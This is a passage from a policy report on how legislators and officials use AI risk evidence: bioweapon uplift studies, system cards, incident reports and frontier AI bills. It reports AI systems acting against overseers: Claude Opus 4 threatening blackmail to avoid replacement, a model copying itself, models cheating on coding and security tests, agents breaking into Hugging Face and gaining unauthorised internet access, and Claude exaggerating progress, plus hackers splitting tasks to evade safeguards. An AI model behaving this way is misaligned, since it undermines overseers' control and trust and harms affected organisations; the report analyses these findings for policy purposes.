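| RAND, January 2024 | About a dozen teams of three | Planned an attack on paper over seven weeks | No statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answered written questions, half of them with GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; neither gain was statistically significant |
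| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups | Drafted a plan for acquiring a weapon in up to two days | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, against 25% without |
| Novice Uplift, February 2026 | Novices | Solved problems on a computer, some for up to 13 hours | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Active Site, February 2026 | 153 novices | Worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, against 6.6% without; not a statistically significant difference |

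The two studies from January 2024 gave little support to the first part of Amodei's claim, that AI could already supply some steps that people couldn't find online. The RAND result is somewhat stronger evidence than it first appears, because RAND's plan for the study barred the teams from using printed books. That rule should have given a chatbot trained on textbooks an advantage over an internet search, but the teams with a chatbot still didn't produce measurably better plans. Both studies were small, however, and OpenAI's had only about 25 people in each group, so a real gain of nearly one point out of ten could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Anthropic's experts may also have been better than RAND's teams at getting useful answers out of a model. The claim about 2023 remains unconfirmed, and nobody outside Anthropic can settle it without the company's data.

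In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the published research, concluded that current AI posed no immediate biological risk. It later appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference. An official could have cited it as a reviewed source, but would still have been relying partly on company documents. The review drew on a test by OpenAI and a safety report by Anthropic, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

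The conclusion was also soon out of date. According to the essay, by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment and thought its models were approaching "high" risk. "Reversed" is too strong, since OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* that month still put both models below the company's High threshold. But in May, the month before the conference, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such a weapon.

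Amodei's prediction of rapid improvement has held up much better than his claim about 2023. The two to three years he gave ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and both studies of planning and problem-solving from around that time found large gains. Anthropic's trial should be read with some caution, since the company designed it, ran it with small groups and used its own model. The Novice Uplift study covered models from several developers, and on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with AI did better than the experts had done with the internet alone.

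The most alarming part of the prediction was that AI would supply every missing piece and so greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. The Active Site trial is the best evidence on that, because it tested hands-on laboratory work, and it found no clear benefit from AI. This fits what OpenAI had argued in the o1 card about laboratory skills. The trial doesn't prove that AI is useless in the laboratory, because very few people in either group finished the core tasks, which makes a difference hard to detect. The group with AI also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 (more than a doubling).

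According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told a reporter in August 2026 that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her remark and the Active Site result both count against the idea that AI had supplied every missing piece by mid-2026. But Amodei had said this would happen only if developers failed to add safeguards, and the leading companies did add them, so his prediction can't be called simply right or wrong. The Active Site trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones available by December 2026.

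## How do officials use system cards and developers' incident reports?

Some legislators quote system cards and incident reports directly in speeches and letters, or repeat what they have read about them in the news. According to the Office of Sen. Britt, a group of US senators who raised concerns about chatbots and self-harm called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison is a bit generous, because a food label lists quantities in a fixed format, while a system card mostly describes experiments. People can easily misjudge a result if they don't know how the experiment was set up.

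### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

The best-known example comes from the system card that Anthropic published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one group of tests, staff asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) told Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

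Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly tended to choose ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

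The testers got the 84% rate after removing the alternatives and priming the model to think about its own goals. The rate is almost no guide to how often a customer would meet this behaviour, and Anthropic found no sign of it in ordinary use. The test still matters because Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than earlier models did, and a model that never chose it would have been more reassuring.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any frontier model it had studied before, and advised against releasing that version even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and gave reasons to discount it. The early version was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent this. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to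 pursue some goal "at any cost", and some used obviously invented names such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic believed that the final version behaved about as well as other released models. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own judgment that the problem was fixed.

In September 2025 Anthropic corrected the card's figures for a test that gave models impossible coding tasks and counted how often they cheated. When the prompt told them not to cheat, Opus 4 cheated 19% of the time, not 5%, and Sonnet 4 cheated 7% of the time, not 10%. That reverses the order of the two models. The caption below the table still names Opus 4 as the better one and credits the prompt with cutting its cheating more than ninefold. On the corrected figures, its cheating fell from 51% to 19%, which is less than threefold. Anthropic had already published the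 right numbers four weeks before the correction, in a document about a different model. The blackmail result is unaffected, but an aide who copied the caption today would repeat a claim that the table contradicts.

### From the card to Congress and Parliament

The finding was in the news within a day. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* mentioned that the emails were fictional, but left out the instruction in the prompt and the lack of other options. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, included both and called the test "highly contrived". Amodei then cited an internal test of the company's newest model in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. He urged Congress to pass transparency rules instead of a ten-year freeze on state regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

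At a House hearing on 25 June, Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether he should be worried. Dunn stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment. But he also said that Claude had resisted being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary", quoting what he described as one of Clark's newsletters. Anthropic's card mentions no such instructions in the blackmail test. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it, and suggested that Congress look for the same behaviour in Chinese models.

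Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park cited the finding in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He said that an Anthropic system had "attempted to blackmail its managing engineer" in an experiment when told of its shutdown, and described this as "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, which republishes the official record).

| Account | Says the setting was artificial | Mentions the prompt about long-term consequences | Mentions the lack of other options | How often it happened |
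| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84% of runs in one version |
| Axios, 23 May 2025 | Yes | No | No | "On multiple occasions" |
| Nolan, 23 May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In most scenarios |
| Representative Dunn, 25 June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Not given |
| Lord Goldsmith, 8 January 2026 | Yes | No | No | Not given |

Neither politician said anything plainly false about the blackmail, and both kept the word "experiment". But a listener would have thought that news of a shutdown was enough to provoke the threat. Goldsmith had only about three minutes, which left little room to describe the method. He was also using the experiment to support a large claim, that governments should prohibit superintelligence until someone knows how to control it, and the conditions he left out limit how far the experiment supports it. Two speeches can't show how often officials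 omit such conditions, but these omissions were avoidable, since the press had published a full account the day after the card came out.

The experiment had no visible effect on the British government's position. Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not address it. He cited the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, which had by then tested more than 30 frontier models.

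*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, June 2025) reported the results of Anthropic's follow-up study, which tested several companies' models. The study made it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of one product, but the scenario was still just as artificial. In April 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science council, disputed the research in a television interview covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Politicians who cite the finding without the test conditions make it easier for critics like Sacks to dismiss it altogether.

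### The 2025 espionage report

An incident report describes something that happened outside a test, so the event can't be contrived in the way a test can. But readers depend even more on the company's account, because they can't run the event again.

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) summarises the report. The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and split the work into small technical steps that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly for important decisions, such as when to move from scanning a target to attacking it and which data to take. Several of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its progress and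 made up credentials that did not work.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, reacted on social media. "Guys wake the f up," he wrote, in a post quoted by Common Dreams, and warned that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in public. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would put open models at a disadvantage. (Open models are ones that anyone can download and run. Meta had released several.)

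Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes an essay from that June in which Murphy accused the leading AI companies of "fraud" and dismissed their talk of ethical AI as "whitewash". The report therefore can't have converted him to regulation, but it gave him an occasion to call for it and perhaps a greater sense of urgency. Despite his distrust of these companies, he believed Anthropic at once, probably because the report described harm done with the company's own product and he saw no reason for Anthropic to make that up.

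The House committee was more careful. On 26 November its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and two subcommittee chairmen asked Amodei to testify at a hearing on 17 December. Of the twelve footnotes in their letter, one cites *The Wall Street Journal* and the rest seem to cite Anthropic's report. The chairmen mentioned that Claude had made up credentials, which many people would have left out of a letter meant to sound alarming. But they wrote, without a source, that the attack had happened despite "strong safeguards", a claim that Anthropic should have to prove. Still, it was sensible to use an unchecked report as grounds for questioning the company that wrote it.

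British accounts were less precise. An MP told the Commons on 10 December that AI had driven the attack "almost entirely", with minimal human involvement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This description is close to Anthropic's own, but it gives little idea that people made the main decisions. In the January debate in the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones cited the campaign as evidence that AI was now "autonomously executing code" to breach the security of nations, then asked for binding legislation.

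### Mythos and the incidents of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous for general release, drew a stronger response. "It's here," Senator Josh Hawley told a reporter in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), adding that legislation was needed. Hawley had already written a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal to set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, had said in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model had led administration officials to reconsider their position. (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.) This is better evidence of persuasion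 than Hawley's remarks, because these officials had started out sceptical of safety concerns.

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI was among the few bodies given early access to Mythos and Fable. British ministers could therefore compare the developer's card with their own institute's results.

That same month, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable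 5's safeguards. If that is right, one company's unreviewed findings helped take another company's product off the market within about a week of its release.

Members of Congress objected to how the government had made the decision. A bipartisan group in the House asked why Commerce had acted and whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). In August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). When an official relies on a published system card, other people can at least see the evidence.

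*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had been trying to cheat on a security test, found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also admitted that it had lowered the models' guardrails for the test.

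On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Mollenkamp puts the maximum fines at $2 million a day for having no switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. Two days is little time to write a bill, so the incident probably affected the bill's timing more than its content.

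Klonick, a law professor, thinks the bill fixes the wrong problem. In her view, the incident showed a company disabling its own safeguards and building a poor container, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She would prefer audits of how companies test models, security standards, liability rules and compulsory incident reports. By her own account the bill requires incident reports, so it is closer to what she wants than she suggests. But she has a point about the switch, because a company can only use one if it knows something has gone wrong, and OpenAI's models took tens of thousands of automated actions inside Hugging Face before anyone noticed.

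Most of the later responses were demands for information. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, and Rozen reported for Reuters that several other lawmakers had recently sent similar requests. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the escape with the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the internet three times. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs, and called for hearings and a full investigation.

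In an August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders used company documents to press the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their promises and pause development. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* lists the promises he meant, such as OpenAI's to "halt further development" if its models reached a critical threshold without strong enough safeguards. The documents show what the companies promised, but whether the models had reached the threshold is a separate question. Sanders declared that they had, and quoted the head of the CIA comparing them to nuclear weapons, but neither statement is a substitute for measuring what the models can do.

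### Are admissions of fault more believable?

Companies have obvious reasons to hide their failures, so a failure they admit to is probably real. US courts accept some statements by absent witnesses on similar grounds, reasoning that nobody would say something so damaging to themselves unless they believed it. Much of the Opus 4 card is credible by this standard. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by telling customers that it had mislaid a training dataset, or that an outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early version.

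The test is about honesty, though, and an honest company can be wrong. Anthropic presumably believed its 5% figure for cheating until it found the mistake. A company also chooses which faults to admit, so a system card that admits some faults may still omit worse ones. Casar's complaint about the logs concerns this selective disclosure.

LeCun, Sacks and Klonick raise a different objection, that some of these admissions don't hurt the company. LeCun and Sacks suspect a plan to win rules that would hurt competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state laws that damage start-ups. Klonick writes that OpenAI's apology for the break-in "doubles as an advertisement", because OpenAI is telling customers and investors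 that its models are extraordinarily capable shortly before it plans to sell shares to the public.

One reasonable reply to Sacks is that his attack was itself a serious setback for a company with federal contracts. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) describes Amodei publicly listing those contracts and the policies on which he agreed with the President. Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in it. Sacks was complaining about Anthropic's influence on state laws as well as its warnings, so the episode doesn't prove that publishing bad news hurts a company, but it does make it harder to believe that fear is simply good for business.

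Whether regulation burdens competitors depends on the rule. Klonick reports that the kill-switch bill would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models trained on at least $100 million of computing. It would therefore apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to most start-ups. However, a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a large company that releases its models openly might find the requirement impossible to meet. This makes LeCun's worry more plausible for this bill than Sacks's. But LeCun worked for a company with open models to protect, and in any case a company's motive for publishing a report doesn't show whether the report is true.

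Klonick does not think that OpenAI staged the break-in, and notes that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for regulation afterwards. Hugging Face had also reported the attack before OpenAI said anything, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on trusting OpenAI. But she distrusts OpenAI's explanation that the break-in showed how capable its models were. Security specialists she quotes attributed it to a badly built test environment. Both explanations could be partly right.

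Considering a developer's self-interest works better for judging single statements than whole documents. The espionage report's finding that Claude invented credentials makes the product look worse and the threat look smaller, so it helps neither sales nor a campaign for regulation. The claim to have found the first attack of its kind could help both, so it needs independent support. Similarly, a senator could accept OpenAI's admission that it had lowered the guardrails and still ask an outside engineer how much skill the escape had taken.

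## What evidence was invoked for state and federal frontier AI bills?

The evidence for a bill can appear in its legislative findings, the committee analysis, the sponsor's memo or speeches, and letters from supporters and opponents, which staff often quote. Of these, only the findings are part of the bill that legislators vote on.

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills a year apart. SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he objected to the evidence behind it. He signed SB 53 (2025), which mostly requires developers to publish how they manage such risks.

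### Findings

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* includes a finding that future AI might create "novel threats to public safety and security", for instance by helping to spread biological weapons. The bill cites no study, report or expert for this. The finding is worded so cautiously that it hardly needs a source, but it also gives no indication of how likely the threat is.

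The findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* name one source, a panel of experts that Newsom set up after the veto. According to the findings, the panel "has recommended sound principles" for policy, and later findings repeat some of those principles, on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The panel's principles are about what a law should do, and the finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks still has no source. Readers have to look in the committee analyses for why legislators believed it.

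### The staff case for SB 1047

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, staff footnoted twelve sources, none of them a journal article or a preprint. Five of the twelve helped to define artificial intelligence. For the claim that frontier models could be catastrophic, staff relied mainly on three:

- a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models
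- a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war
- a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank

The first two came from supporters of SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the committee in support. The signatures still carry some weight because they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But a signature only records an opinion, and legislators can't check the reasoning behind a one-sentence statement.

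Staff used these letters to answer Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which had written that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". Staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said otherwise, and quoted Hinton and Bengio praising the bill. Their reply is evidence that serious people hold the view the trade group dismissed, but not evidence of what any model can do.

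Wiener told the committee that safety tests by developers and independent auditors had found no hazardous capabilities in current models, but had found "warning signs" that much larger models might have them. He didn't name a test in the passage that staff quoted. The footnotes don't cite the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI had published a year earlier.

Two months later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reproduced several pages of the Senate analysis, with credit, including both open letters and the think-tank report. It opened with a third open letter, in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

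Committee staff took their new technical evidence from unusual sources, a leak posted on Twitter and OpenAI's guide for customers. The bill would make a company responsible for someone else's model if it gave the model enough extra training, and staff doubted that the drafters had set the amount correctly. According to the leak, GPT-4's original training data came to 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Staff worked out from the guide that a model's behaviour starts to change after about 200,000 tokens of extra training. They warned that the leak "may not be entirely reliable", and the committee proposed letting a state agency revise the bill's thresholds as new evidence came in.

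The argument hardly depended on the accuracy of the figure leaked on Twitter. Even if that figure were a thousand times too high, the extra training would still be tiny by comparison. The other half of the argument was weaker, because OpenAI's guide was about changes in behaviour generally and staff had no source for how much extra training makes a safe model dangerous. They more or less admitted this, which is why they wanted a way to update the number. This is also one of the few cases where a reader can trace a specific change in a bill to a specific unreviewed document.

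### Did opponents of SB 1047 have better evidence?

The supporters' letters contained a little more evidence than the staff's footnotes. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm quoted METR, which had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. About a year earlier, METR had judged that developers needed to check whether more capable systems could copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

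Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, cited a paper in *Science* by 25 scientists on extreme risks from AI. The paper sets out a shared position and doesn't report an experiment. Most of the letter was about OpenAI's conduct, such as what they called the premature release of GPT-4 in India, in breach of the company's safety procedures. They had worked at OpenAI, so the letter is useful testimony about whether the company keeps its promises. They also wrote that truly dangerous systems "have not yet been built". A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also conceded that the extreme capabilities the bill targeted did not yet exist.

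Supporters were therefore making a prediction that no study of 2024 models could have proved. The best available evidence would have been measurements of how fast the relevant abilities were improving, but supporters offered very few.

Opponents didn't cite stronger evidence. In the passages that staff quoted, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce pointed to a presidential order and to federal guidelines still in preparation, but to no research. Its most effective argument needed none. The bill asked developers to judge whether a model was safe before they trained it, and the coalition said this was impossible, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the coalition had misread the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff agreed with the coalition that the judgement was impossible, and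 the committee removed the provision. (It can't have been quite the change the coalition wanted, since the provision had offered developers a way out of the bill's other duties.)

The coalition also claimed that the bill would "inevitably" discourage innovation. Like the supporters' claim, this was an empirical prediction, and the quoted passages do not estimate the size of the effect. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had issued similar warnings about the EU's AI Act and that no exodus had followed. This evidence was also weak, because the Act had come into force only three weeks before they wrote and its rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

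Opponents also had eminent experts. CalChamber (2024) publicised a *Fortune* commentary by a well-known computer scientist, a letter from the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and another from academics at about nine campuses, including Stanford. Since Hinton and Bengio were on the other side, a legislator without technical training couldn't have settled the question by counting names.

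### The veto and the expert panel

In his veto message, Newsom refused to settle for a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the message in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

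He didn't ask for peer review or say what result would satisfy him. The word "trajectory" suggests he would accept evidence about where capabilities were heading, and he wrote that California couldn't afford to wait for a catastrophe. So the message doesn't support the view that legislators need proof of harm before they act.

Newsom didn't apply the standard to his own main objection either, which was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He may be right, but he gave no source in the quoted text, and this is the same kind of prediction that Wiener was making. He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, but that is mostly a question of what a law should cover, which better data on capabilities wouldn't resolve.

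After the veto, the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted that "evidence-based" policy had suddenly become fashionable among critics of SB 1047, and suggested that some of them wanted to prevent any regulation at all. It conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon. It favored having companies commit in advance to specific safeguards that would apply only if tests showed that a model had a specific dangerous ability. It said SB 1047 would have required companies to write and keep such commitments. If so, the bill would have produced some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing.

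Newsom then commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published it in June 2025. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*. Her involvement makes the report more persuasive than another letter from the bill's supporters would have been. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) said in its statement on the signing of SB 53 that the report was based on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks they pose.

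Wiener relied heavily on the report by the state's experts. In his statement for the July analysis, he cited it for "growing evidence" of severe risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A press release from his office also pointed to AI companies' "own reporting" of worrying jumps in capability, so company documents were still part of the case for the bill even after the state had convened its own experts.

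The working group recommended that AI companies be open about their risk assessments, partly because they know the most about their own models. It compared these companies with tobacco firms, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also recommended a system for reporting incidents and rules that could change with the technology. SB 53 adopted versions of all three recommendations, and it lets developers use a system card to meet some of its publication requirements.

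The bill's backers also dropped advice that proved unpopular. In July the committee added compulsory outside audits from 2030, which staff said carried out the working group's recommendation on third-party assessment. Although the evidence for audits hadn't changed over the summer, the backers had removed them by September, in a round of cuts that staff said were meant "to address opposition concerns".

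It is hard to tell how much the report's evidence influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, because the bill had also changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047. A rule that makes a company publish its safety plans needs less evidence to justify it than one that could keep a product off the market, so Newsom could reasonably have signed SB 53 on the evidence available in 2024.

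### What SB 53's analysis cited

Staff cited more research for SB 53 than for SB 1047. The table compares the sources cited in the SB 1047 analyses with those cited in the background on frontier models and their risks in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. It leaves out statutes, government documents and general reference works.

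| Kind of document | SB 1047, April and June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None | Two, both cited in their preprint versions: one on how persuasive chatbots are, one on how they flatter users |
| Journal comment | None | One, on a drug-design system that proposed chemical weapons |
| Preprint | None | Two: the MIT class exercise on pandemics, and Apollo Research's tests for scheming |
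| Company document | OpenAI's Senate testimony; its guide for customers | System cards for GPT-4 and Claude 4; OpenAI's launch page for o3; an essay by Sam Altman |
| Expert or think-tank report | Center for a New American Security | *International AI Safety Report*; the working group's report |
| Forecast | None | *AI 2027* |
| Open letter | Three | One, the extinction statement |
| News | One article | Seven articles |
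| Other | A leak on Twitter; an investment firm's blog | A Stanford Law School web post on GPT-4 and the bar exam; a web post on chief executives' predictions about human-level AI |

The two papers in the top row had passed peer review by the time staff cited them, one at a conference and one at a journal. Staff still linked to the arXiv versions, probably because they were free and easy to find. Counting arXiv links would therefore wrongly classify both papers as unreviewed.

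The comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the source most likely to impress a sceptic. It reports that a drug-discovery system, with one setting reversed to reward toxicity, generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. These were computer predictions, and nobody made the chemicals. The bigger problem is that SB 53 covers only very large general-purpose models, and this was a specialised one. The comment therefore supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047 better than it supports either bill.

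The MIT exercise has a similar problem, because it had no comparison group and so couldn't measure marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older tools such as search engines. The working group had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, and staff adopted that standard. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, reported in the Claude 4 system card, did have a comparison group, but staff cited the card for its blackmail test, not for this trial.

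Staff became more careful in how they described the blackmail. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", who was fictional, and in September that it had "indicated an intent" to do so. They didn't mention either time that Anthropic had left the model only two options. Staff also described Apollo's finding that a model had copied itself to avoid replacement as "suggesting a goal of self-preservation". But Apollo had told the models to pursue a goal, and the model may have copied itself just to keep pursuing it.

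Still, staff told members that these results came from research settings, that experts disagreed considerably about the risk of losing control of AI, and that the evidence was limited. They cited the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, in which early rules may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. This was a fair account of the choice legislators faced, and much better than the SB 1047 analyses, which relied mainly on the concerns of prominent people. Anthropic, which supplied the staff's most alarming example, also supported SB 53.

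### New York and Congress

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and presented it as building on California's framework. Using one state's law to argue for another's is sensible for companies that would otherwise face two sets of rules, but it adds no new evidence that the rules are needed.

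Recent incidents have become the main argument for frontier AI bills in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a September letter in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. The senators wrote that attacks by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure.

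An actual break-in, such as the one at Hugging Face in July, is better evidence than an open letter. But it showed only that agents could get into one company's systems from a badly contained test, not that they could cause havoc across the country. The senators had introduced the bill a year earlier, so the incidents can explain their urgency but not why they wrote it. The bill was still waiting for a vote in mid-September 2026.

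Opponents of federal action cited even less evidence. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" in a post. Trump also mentioned China's plans and a Google plant in Finland in the post, but cited no research on what AI systems can do.

Three other senators were negotiating a separate bill that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block some releases. Reuters had learned the terms from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill's text had not been published, so there were no findings to check.

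In September, Solender reports, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were championing their own bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, compares Trahan's revised version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and reports that none of the three was law. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. If one passes, officials deciding whether to block a model could use test results that the sponsors of SB 1047 did not have.

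## How do evaluators' and think tanks' data series enter policy?

A system card describes one model at one moment. Officials who want to know how fast AI is improving need figures collected the same way year after year, and a handful of organisations produce most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates training compute, the amount of computation used to train each model. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts, and Stanford University publishes an annual AI Index. Legislators have written training compute directly into law. The other figures appear mainly in economic reports, staff analyses and ministers' answers.

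### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer can calculate the figure before anyone has tested the model, which avoids the problem opponents of SB 1047 raised of judging a model that doesn't exist yet.

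Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills in its database. If a developer publishes a total, Epoch records it. If not, Epoch prefers to count the operations, using a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce its output. Training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes about six in total. If a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters once on 15 trillion tokens, the training takes about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

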